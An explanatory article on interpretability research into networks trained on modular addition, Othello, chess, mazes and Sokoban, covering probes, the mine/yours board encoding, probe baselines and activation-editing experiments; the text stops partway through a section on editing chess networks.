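# What interpretability found inside networks trained on Othello, chess, mazes and Sokoban

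## Why researchers study networks trained on games

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and how they compute it. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called parameters or weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The finished network is in effect a program that no one wrote by hand. Anyone with a copy can inspect its intermediate values, called activations, but these are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and researchers have to work out what they represent.

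Some interpretability researchers study networks trained on Othello, chess, mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They use games because a game has an exact state at every step, which a short program can compute. Anyone can therefore check a claim about what such a network represents against that state.

### Between toy networks and language models

The best-understood networks are tiny. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The sum wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had one layer, worked with vectors of 128 numbers and contained 512 neurons, for a total of roughly 227,000 weights. The researchers recovered the network's method of addition from those weights.

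The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, the first step converts the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle of the network then combines these values by a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and by the matching identity for the sine. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct sum. A single frequency would do this badly, because the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well: in the example that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) works through, the answer is 13, and 12 and 14 come close behind. The network of Nanda and colleagues adds the scores from five frequencies. The waves reinforce one another at the correct sum and largely cancel elsewhere.

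Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

Even here, "fully" needs some qualification, because the other 79 neurons kept their original activations in that test. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work had not fully explained how the separate neurons combine to produce a correct answer. In their account of a two-layer network, each neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so the noise cancels much as it would in a majority vote. An algorithm found in one trained network also may not describe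 another trained on the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the procedure above the "clock", found networks that had learned a different one, the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

Large language models are hard to study, and their enormous size is only part of the reason. Suppose someone claims that a certain activation in a language model stands for sarcasm. No program can compute the correct value for every sentence, so the claim can't be checked exactly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of ground truth as a reason for studying a game network. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a tension between toy models that are clean but too simple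 and language models that are real but messy.

Othello-GPT, the most studied of the game networks, has about 25 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the modular-addition network, yet researchers can still compute the true state of the board after every move. They can also change the rules of the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on altered versions of Othello, including one in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured row, so that the same list of moves leads to a different board. *MetaOthello* also defines "world model", a term that causes much confusion, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the true state of whatever produced the data. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means something stronger, an explicit model that predicts how the state will change.

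Researchers don't know how far lessons from Othello carry over to language models. Nanda himself calls the extrapolation speculative, because Othello has far fewer states than the world that language describes, and because Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than its task needs, whereas language models always have too few.

### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting with Black, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. Every outflanked disc flips to the mover's colour, and one move may flip a long row or several rows. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits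 the turn. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) lists three conditions for a legal move: the square is empty, the move flanks an opposing line, and it is that player's turn.

Flipping makes Othello useful to researchers, and three moves are enough to show why. Letters name the columns and numbers name the rows. The game starts with four discs in the centre, arranged as Reversi Pro's *Official Rules of Reversi (Othello)* specifies.

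| Move | Disc that flips | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D5, E4 | D4, E5 |
| Black plays F5 | E5, to black | D5, E4, E5, F5 | D4 |
| White plays F6 | E5, to white | D5, E4, F5 | D4, E5, F6 |
| Black plays E6 | E5, to black | D5, E4, E5, E6, F5 | D4, F6 |

In an Othello game recorded as "F5, F6, E6", the disc on E5 changes colour three times, although nobody plays there. After White plays F6, the disc stays white even though it stands between black discs on D5 and F5, because only a newly placed disc can outflank. E5 does not appear in the record, so one has to work through the moves in order to find the disc's colour at each point. It is much easier to tell whether a square is empty, because a square that has received a disc never becomes empty again.

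White now has two legal replies, D6 and F4. If E5 were white instead of black, White would have six: C5, D6, E3, E7, F4 and G5. Changing one disc can change which moves are legal across the board, and experimenters use this when they edit a network's activations.

### Othello-GPT and the other networks

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to find out whether a network that sees only lists of moves comes to represent the board. Its input is a sequence of tokens, the units into which a language model divides text. There are 60 of them, one for each square except the four that start occupied. Nothing in the input shows that the squares form a grid. No token stands for a forfeited turn either, so a pass leaves no direct trace in the record. (Li and colleagues list the four opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, a mirror image of the usual labelling,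 which matters to anyone comparing square names across papers.)

The network has 8 layers and represents each move in the sequence by a vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the *residual stream*: every layer reads it and adds its own output to it. Within a layer, 8 *attention heads* act first, each copying information from some positions in the sequence to others. Since the network may not look at later moves, the copying runs only from earlier positions. Then come the *MLP neurons*, 2,048 in each layer, which process every position separately. In symbols, a layer takes the vector x and computes

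x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs), and then x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP neurons).

A final step converts the finished vector into one score per square, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next move. Because the stream is a running sum, researchers can split any weighted sum of its entries into the contributions of individual heads and neurons. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relies heavily on this property.

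The main version of Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability, regardless of its quality. Othello-GPT therefore plays legally, with an illegal top prediction in about one in 10,000 positions, but it was not trained to win. Li and colleagues also collected roughly 140,000 championship games between human players, who were presumably trying to win, and trained a second version on about 112,000 of them.

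Other groups have taken the same approach to other games. Some chess studies examine language models that continue the written record of a game, and others examine the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built to play well.

| Game | Network | Architecture, with size where known | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Othello-GPT | Transformer, 8 layers, 25 million parameters | Predict the next move in random legal games |
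| Othello | Championship version of Othello-GPT | Transformer, 8 layers | Predict the next move in human games |
| Altered Othello | Networks of Chawla and colleagues | Transformer, 8 layers, width 512 | Predict the next legal move under one or two sets of rules |
| Mazes | Maze-solving networks | Transformer | Write out a path through a maze given as text |
| Chess | Chess language models | Transformer | Continue the record of a game |
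| Chess | Leela Chess Zero | Transformer | Predict strong moves and the result of the game |
| Sokoban | Main Sokoban agent | Recurrent convolutional network (not a transformer) | Solve puzzles, by trial and reward |

### The basic methods

The simplest way to look for a board inside a network is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact, such as the colour of the piece on E5, from the activations. A powerful probe can mislead because it may compute the fact itself. In the extreme case, as Nanda points out, it could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. This is much harder for a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations. But even a linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

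To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers carry out an *intervention*, changing activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the position above, they might edit the activations until a probe classifies E5 as white. If the network uses that stored colour to choose its moves, its predictions should then cover six squares instead of two.

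Two common interventions need no probe. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, such as two games that differ in one move, and copies selected activations from one run into the other. If the output shifts towards the other game's output, those activations carry the relevant difference. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the network then performs worse, the component matters, but the result doesn't show what it does. With enough such tests, researchers can sometimes isolate a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that carry out one identifiable computation.

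The *logit lens* shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer. It applies the network's final scoring step to the residual stream at each intermediate layer, skipping the layers that remain, to produce a provisional list of moves.

All these methods start from a question that the researcher has already thought of, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a large learned dictionary while using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept. This is hard to check in a language model, but with Othello researchers can compare each feature with the true contents of the board over thousands of positions.

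### Look-ahead, search and plans

Representing the present board is different from considering future ones. *Look-ahead* here means that a network represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one. *Search* is look-ahead that compares several alternative lines of play. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that the network represents and that influences what it does.

Looking ahead, having a plan and searching do not always occur together. If a network at a fork in a maze has activations that contain the route through the left-hand passage, and it turns left because of that route, it has looked ahead and has a plan, but it has not searched. To search, it would also have to represent the right-hand passage and compare the two.

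A strong move doesn't show that a network looked ahead. After training on millions of positions, a network may have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually calls for a certain reply, without representing anything that happens afterwards. In a maze, a habit of stepping towards the exit will often give the correct turn. Because the move would be the same with or without look-ahead, the evidence has to come at least partly from inside the network. Researchers look for activations that encode a later move, and test whether altering them changes the current move. Othello-GPT's task requires no look-ahead, since the legality of a move depends only on the current board and whose turn it is.

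### Four questions for every result

Papers in this field use the word "understand" for different achievements. Four questions help distinguish these achievements. The modular-addition network is the standard for comparison because the researchers who studied it could offer an answer to each question.

1. Can a probe read the state from the activations? In Othello-GPT it can, almost without error. A convincing result also needs a comparison with an untrained network, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

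2. Does the network use what the probe reads? Only an intervention can settle this. A representation might be a by-product that no later layer consults, or it might serve in some positions while a cheaper shortcut serves in others.

3. Do researchers know how the network computes the state? One can locate a stored board, and edit it successfully, while having no idea how eight layers derived it from a list of moves. Nanda suggests treating the board as a checkpoint that divides the problem in two: how the early layers get from the moves to the board, and how the late layers get from the board to the legal moves.

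4. Can a written description replace the network's parts without loss? This is by far the hardest demand, and it exposes gaps that a persuasive diagram can hide. Singh and colleagues attempt it in Othello-GPT by substituting small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, for individual neurons. Any such result involves two quantities, the share of the network that the description covers and the damage that the substitution does. For modular addition these were 433 neurons out of 512 and a 3% rise in a loss that was already minute.

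## Reading the board from a network's activations

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. To find out whether its activations contain the board state, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict what stood on each of the 64 squares. Each probe took the residual stream x at the latest move, after one of the eight layers, and output probabilities for black, white and empty. The researchers trained the probes on four-fifths of the data and measured errors on the rest.

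They tried two kinds of probe. The linear one computes softmax(Wx), where W is a grid of weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The two-layer one computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe combine facts in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, after each layer of three networks: one untrained, one trained on championship games and one trained on random games.

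| Layer | Linear probe, untrained | Linear probe, championship | Linear probe, random | Two-layer probe, untrained | Two-layer probe, championship | Two-layer probe, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
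| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error never fell below 20.4%, only a few points better than on a network with random weights. The two-layer probes' error fell to 1.7%. Their extra power can't fully explain this, because it hardly helped on the untrained network, where the error stayed near 25%. On the trained network, the error also fell steadily from layer 1 to layer 7, as one would expect if successive layers were working out the board. On the championship network, the two-layer probes' lowest error was 9.4%. That network was trained on far fewer games, and it was learning to predict human choices, for which a complete board may be less useful.

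Even a 25% error rate is much better than guessing. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, an average of about 47% over a game, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A footnote in the paper gives 47% as the error of this constant guess, but that must be its accuracy. A probe on an untrained network does better because any trace of the moves in the network's activations helps it tell occupied squares from empty ones.

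Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. This looked like a counterexample to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each feature as a direction in activation space, which many researchers work from. Attention heads and MLP neurons both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so it would be odd for a network to store a fact in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

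### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues removed the counterexample by keeping the linear probe and changing the labels. They labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. With the old labels, their linear probes were only about 75% accurate in almost every layer. With the new ones, accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% in a later one, slightly better than the 98.7% that two-layer probes reached with the old labels. They used the network that Li and colleagues had trained and tested the probes on 1,000 unseen games.

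A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Take an occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Write black as +1 and white as −1. The colour of the disc is then m × p:

| To move | p | Disc | m | m × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | +1 | yours | −1 | −1 | white |
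| White | −1 | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | yours | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose that some weighted sum am + bp + k were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases require

a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0,

and adding them gives 2k > 0. The two white cases require

−a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0,

and adding them gives 2k < 0. No number k satisfies both conditions, so no choice of weights works. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR, and it is the textbook example of something that a linear classifier cannot learn.

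When Black is to move, p is +1 and the colour is simply m, so a probe restricted to these positions can read the colour perfectly with a positive weight on m. When White is to move, the colour is −m, so the weight has to be negative. A probe trained on every position has to use the same weight in both cases, so the positive and negative contributions to that weight cancel.

This also explains why linear probes on black/white labels score 75%. A probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73.5% (47% for the empty squares plus half of the remaining 53%), which is almost as high.

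The two-layer probe escapes because two ReLU units are enough to multiply m by p:

m × p = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

When m and p agree, one of the units gives 2 and the other 0, so the result is +1. When they differ, both give 0 and the result is −1. Nanda suspected that the successful probes of Li and colleagues did something similar, extracting whose turn it was and whose disc it was, then combining the two. If so, the probe rather than Othello-GPT performed the last step in finding the colour.

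Relative labels are the natural ones for predicting legal moves. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the same squares remain legal. A network that uses mine and yours can therefore apply one set of weights to both players, while one that used black and white would have to learn the rule twice. The relative labels do look strange to a human player, because they don't follow a disc's colour. In the example game F5, F6, E6, the disc on E5 changes colour at every move, yet it is "yours" each time because the player who just moved has captured it. The disc on D5 stays black throughout, but its label goes from yours to mine and back to yours.

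### How the encoding came to light

Nanda came across the encoding during about 20 hours of work on Othello-GPT, mostly over one weekend. He suspected that the two-layer probes, and the elaborate method of editing activations that Li and colleagues built on them, were more powerful than necessary, and that there was a simpler underlying structure. He began by using activation patching and other tools to look for individual neurons he could interpret, rather than training more probes.

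Some neurons fired on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. (Nanda numbers the rows from zero.) Described by player instead of colour, both cases fit one rule, that D1 belongs to the opponent ("yours") and E2 to the player about to move ("mine"). Nanda later added a third condition, that C0 is blank. The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so together the conditions make C0 a legal move.

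He then trained separate linear probes on odd moves and on even moves. Each was nearly perfect on its own half of the data, and their directions were almost exact negatives of each other. Either probe also worked fairly well on the other half once he flipped its output, though less well in the corners. If the network stores m and the probe has to supply the sign, the two directions must be opposite.

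Nanda's first probes had an easier task than those of Li and colleagues because he left out the opening and closing moves of each game, where the activations behaved oddly. In their later paper, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained one probe on relative labels. Nanda reports that, before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg, who co-authored both the original paper and the later one, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Haoxing Du had meanwhile noticed the same encoding in networks that play Go.

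### Smaller networks and language models

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and found the same encoding, which suggests that the earlier result was not a fluke of one set of weights. In their eight-layer network, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" scored 90.8% after the first layer, 97.1% after the third and 99.5% after the sixth. Probes for "black" and "white" stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% throughout.

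They also trained networks with fewer layers, and with one attention head per layer instead of eight. The smallest, with a single layer and a single head, still chose a legal move about 95% of the time. A probe's accuracy depended on which layer it read and very little on how many layers followed. Linear probes reading the first layer's output were about equally accurate, at roughly 90%, in networks of one, four and eight layers. Whether this means that a single layer computes most of the board depends on how much of the board is easy to guess.

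Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the question to seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), training each on Othello games both from scratch and after pretraining on ordinary text. When trained on all the random games, every model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining gave no clear benefit, and with fewer games it often made the results worse.

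Their evidence about representations is of a different kind from a probe's. They objected that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges information as a whole. So they took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, in one version from matched positions and in another without any matching. They then measured the cosine similarity of the mapped activations to the second model's. Cosine similarity is 100% for vectors that point the same way and zero for vectors at right angles. For random games the scores ran from 74.2% to 93.1% with matched positions and from 72.6% to 97.2% without. (The abstract speaks of up to 99%, but the highest value in the main table is 97.2%.)

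It is hard to agree with Yuan and Søgaard that this is stronger evidence for a world model than probing. The scores show that two models organise their activations alike, but that could be because both track the number of moves played and the last square taken. No score compares the activations with the true contents of a square. The main results also lack a comparison with untrained models, which was essential to Li and colleagues' argument. The models being compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and by the paper's figures their top prediction on random games was still illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not yet an accurate representation of which moves are legal. The study does show that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but not that they represent the contents of each square.

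### Squares and contents as separate factors

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. A plain list of these directions does not indicate that "mine on E5" and "mine on F5" describe the same state, or that "mine on E5" and "empty on E5" describe the same square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) investigated whether a smaller set of shared parts could generate all 192 directions.

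They borrowed a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured facts in vectors. Each square s has a vector r_s, and each of the three possible contents c has a vector f_c. To represent the fact that square s holds content c, one multiplies every entry of r_s by every entry of f_c, which gives a grid of numbers, written r_s f_cᵀ. The whole board is the sum of 64 such grids,

B = Σ r_s f_{y(s)}ᵀ,

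where y(s) is whatever stands on square s. To look up a square, one computes the score r_sᵀ B f_c for each of the three contents and takes the highest. If the square vectors all have length one and stand at right angles to one another, the terms for the other 63 squares vanish, and the score shrinks to the product of f_{y(s)} and f_c. With content vectors of equal length, that is greatest for the right answer.

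The probe learns the square vectors, the content vectors and a linear map from the residual stream to B. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, it reached 99% accuracy after layer 7. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Since 64 vectors of 52 numbers can't all be at right angles, the probe has to work despite some interference between squares. The grid B has 104 entries, fewer than the 128 dimensions Nanda estimated for the board from two directions per square. Each content needed at least two numbers, with one axis separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "yours".

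Lee and colleagues tested whether the tensor product probe could be smaller only because the 192 directions were redundant in some unstructured way. They compressed the ordinary linear probe with a standard method that doesn't use the division into squares and contents. At the same size as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe scored 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. The division into squares and contents therefore captures structure that generic compression misses.

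The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which is not given in the input. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by giving every combination of square and content a random vector and adding up the vectors for real Othello positions. Distance then explained 24% of the variation, so some of the layout comes from the statistics of Othello positions and the design of the probe. When they gave the squares random contents as well, the figure dropped to 3%.

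With 64 numbers per square, Lee and colleagues' probe is the linear probe rewritten in another form, so recovering the original directions from it is expected. With 56 numbers a pure rewrite is impossible, but the recovered directions still closely resemble the originals. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and contents separately or multiplies them together. Their method also requires the researcher to know in advance which structure to look for, which is easy for a board game and much harder for language.

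### What a probe score is worth

A probe can score well because its target is easy to guess, so every study in this area needs a baseline, but the reported baselines differ. Li and colleagues report errors of 26.7% to 28.9% for linear probes on an untrained network, or an accuracy of about 71% to 73%. Nanda and colleagues describe the same kind of baseline but report an accuracy of 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score higher than that, so it can hardly be the best a linear probe can do with random weights, and Li and colleagues' figure is the safer comparison. Nanda and colleagues also report an accuracy of 61.8% for always naming the most common content of a square at that point in the game.

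None of these baselines isolates what is difficult about Othello, namely keeping track of the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, constructed one that does. He proposes to read every probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score obtainable from a stated set of simple facts about the input. The *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from the whole input, which for Othello is exactly 100%, since the moves determine the board. The *headroom* is the distance between them, and the informative quantity is the share of it that a probe recovers:

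share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg computed three baselines for Othello, each using more information than the last. The first used the square's position and the move number, and its accuracy was 62%. The second added whether either player had played on the square in the last four moves and how far the square was from the latest move, which raised accuracy to 66%. The third also included whether anyone had ever played on the square, which player had, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and it reached 80% on black/white/empty labels and 81% on mine/yours/empty labels. On occupied squares alone, the figures were 64% and 65%. So about two-thirds of the time, a disc has its original colour, either because it never flipped or because it flipped back, and a predictor can label it correctly without computing any flips.

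Against this floor, the old results look quite different. On 1,000 fresh random games, Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%. With the rounded floor of 80%, the share it recovered is

(74.5 − 80) / (100 − 80) = −5.5 / 20 ≈ −0.28,

or −0.30 with Garg's unrounded numbers. Here the sign matters more than the size. A record of who placed each disc predicts its colour better than a linear probe reading the network does. For mine and yours, the linear probe scored 98.6%, and the share is

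(98.6 − 81) / (100 − 81) = 17.6 / 19 ≈ 0.93,

which Garg gives as 92%. Almost everything that remains to be learned about the board once one ignores the flips is available to a weighted sum of the activations.

Garg obtained the 80% floor with a more flexible kind of predictor than the linear probe, which may have made the comparison unfair, so he repeated it with linear predictors throughout. The black/white probe still fell short of the floor, which was now 76%. He also tested whether the network's activations improve a prediction that already uses the record of who placed each disc. Adding them lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on black/white labels and raised it by 18 points on mine/yours labels.

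Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 89.2% and recovered 45% of the headroom. Li and colleagues did much better, with an error of 1.7%, which would amount to about 91% of the headroom against the same floor. Garg's result is probably worse because he had only about 4,700 positions per square, and he describes his scores as lower bounds. He also points out that the floor depends on which simple facts the baseline can use. A baseline that estimated the flips by a rough rule would score higher than 81% and leave less headroom.

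The 81% floor also changes how to read the result for small networks. An accuracy of 91% after a single layer is 10 points above the floor, about half of the 19 points that the flips contribute. The comparison is rough because Hazineh and colleagues used other networks and other games, but it suggests that one layer can account for many of the flips, though far from all of them.

### Chess transcripts

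The idea of looking for a board inside a network trained on game records began with chess. Li and colleagues took it from *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, a 2021 paper by Toshniwal, Wiseman and others that trained language models on sequences of chess moves. The models predicted legal moves with high accuracy and, judging by their predictions, appeared to keep track of the pieces. The paper did not examine the form of any internal representation.

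In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied a network that reads the written record of a chess game and predicts the next character. He trained probes to recover the positions of the pieces from its activations, as others had done for Othello. He then looked for the skill of the players, which is not part of the board position. He used the players' Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, as the correct answers.

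Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35, since the early moves reveal little about skill. Even on an untrained network, the probe's average error was only 215 points, because most of the ratings lay in a narrow range and a guess near the middle was usually close. A low error was therefore not good evidence that the trained network had learned to represent skill. Karvonen then trained the probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. On this test it did significantly better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

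Estimating player skill can help a network predict human moves, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. The random games used to train Othello-GPT have no such differences in skill. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, whereas the board probe was most accurate earlier. Karvonen conjectured from this that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. The order of the layers is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

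Garg did not calculate a floor for chess, though one would be useful. Nanda remarks that the board state is much easier to compute in chess than in Othello, because pieces never change colour, and that one can often find a piece by looking up its last move. A simple summary of the move record might therefore predict most squares correctly. If so, high accuracy for piece positions is weaker evidence of a demanding computation in chess than in Othello.

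### Reading is not using

Probes can also read facts about moves. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's residual stream to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and to identify which of the three conditions for legality an illegal move broke. The probes separated these classes accurately. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" had a cosine similarity of −0.83, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Cao and colleagues did this work because they think decoding a board reveals little about how a network captures the rules that lead from one board to the next. But their evidence also comes from probes, and they left for later work the question of whether changing these activations would change the network's moves.

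Comparing a probe's score with a good baseline rules out that the score reflects only easy guesses, but it can't show that the network uses the information. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that probing is correlational. A probe might be detecting a later consequence of the representation the network uses.

Hazineh and colleagues found evidence that a probe can read the board from activations that the network does not use to choose its move. In their one-layer networks, a linear probe could read much of the board, but when they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves did not change to match. In a network with four layers and one head per layer, the moves did change to match. In the last two layers of the eight-layer network, the probe scored 99.5%, about as high as in any other layer, but edits there had no apparent effect on the next move. Hazineh and colleagues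 suggest that the network uses the board in its middle layers and has finished using it by the last two.

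## Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe reads, Li and colleagues designed an intervention test that later studies adopted:

1. Choose a partial game and compute the true board, B.
2. Pick one square and give it a new content. Call the altered board B′, and compute its N legal moves with an ordinary program.
3. Run the network on the original list of moves, but change the activations partway through so that a probe reads B′ instead of B.
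4. Take the N squares with the highest scores. Count every illegal square among them, and every legal square missing from them, as an error.

In the example game F5, F6, E6, changing E5 from black to white adds four legal replies to the original two, D6 and F4. An unedited network ranks D6 and F4 first, and there is no reason to expect it to rank the four new moves above other squares. If its top six includes none of them, it makes eight errors, because it includes four illegal squares and omits four legal ones. A perfect edit would produce no errors. Each illegal square in the top six takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that with an average error of 0.12, at most 6% of the test positions contained any mistake.

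An edit that did nothing would score perfectly if B and B′ had the same legal moves. In a recent version of the test, Lee and colleagues therefore confirm that the legal moves differ in every case.

### Two ways to edit a disc

Li and colleagues edited the residual stream x at the latest move by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the output of the two-layer probe, and L is a loss that grows as the probe gives less probability to the altered board. The derivative gives the direction in which a small change to x would raise the loss fastest, so the edit moves x a step of size α in the opposite direction, and repeats. Probe training uses the same loss but adjusts the probe's weights instead of the activations.

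One such edit was not enough, because the vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the original board and attention heads in later layers copy it forward. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, and after layer 6 the probe read the original colour again. They then repeated the edit after each remaining layer, and the network eventually stopped reversing it. The best results came from starting after layer 4 and editing five layers. Starting earlier disturbs activations that do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting much later leaves too few layers to compute moves from the new board.

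On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the edits cut the average error from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 that legal play can't reach, they cut it from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for a board that never occurs, so it must work them out from the contents of the squares. However, the legality of a move depends on individual lines of discs, and an unreachable board can consist of lines that also occur in legal games.

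Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares mattered for a given prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost all the large falls came from changing squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network was predicting strong players' choices.

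Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient method with one addition per layer,

x′ = x + αw,

where w is the linear probe's direction for the new content of the square, such as "mine on E5". The addition raises the probe's score for that content, w·x, by α|w|². They also tested erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. The average errors over 1,000 positions were:

| Change to the square | No edit | Gradient method | Single vector |
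|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gap between 0.12 and 0.10 is ten wrong squares in 1,000 positions, so the methods are about equally good for flips. The success of erasing is more striking, because an occupied square never becomes empty in a real game.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers. They suggest that later layers still use information written before the edit, or that the network repairs itself, as language models sometimes do when researchers disable a component. But Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer in their own networks, and the effect depended on both the layer and the length of the game. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another network of the same design and flipped two discs at once with a single edit after layer 4. The newly illegal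 moves disappeared from the network's predictions, and the newly legal ones became as likely as the other legal moves.

### Removing chess pieces and changing playing strength

Random Othello games are artificial data. According to Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they edited the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Karvonen suspected that its training set was too small. He trained chess networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, about 120 times as many as in the championship set.

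To test an edit, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" at several layers and sampled five moves. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves, over 5,000 positions, that were legal on the board without the piece and on the true board.

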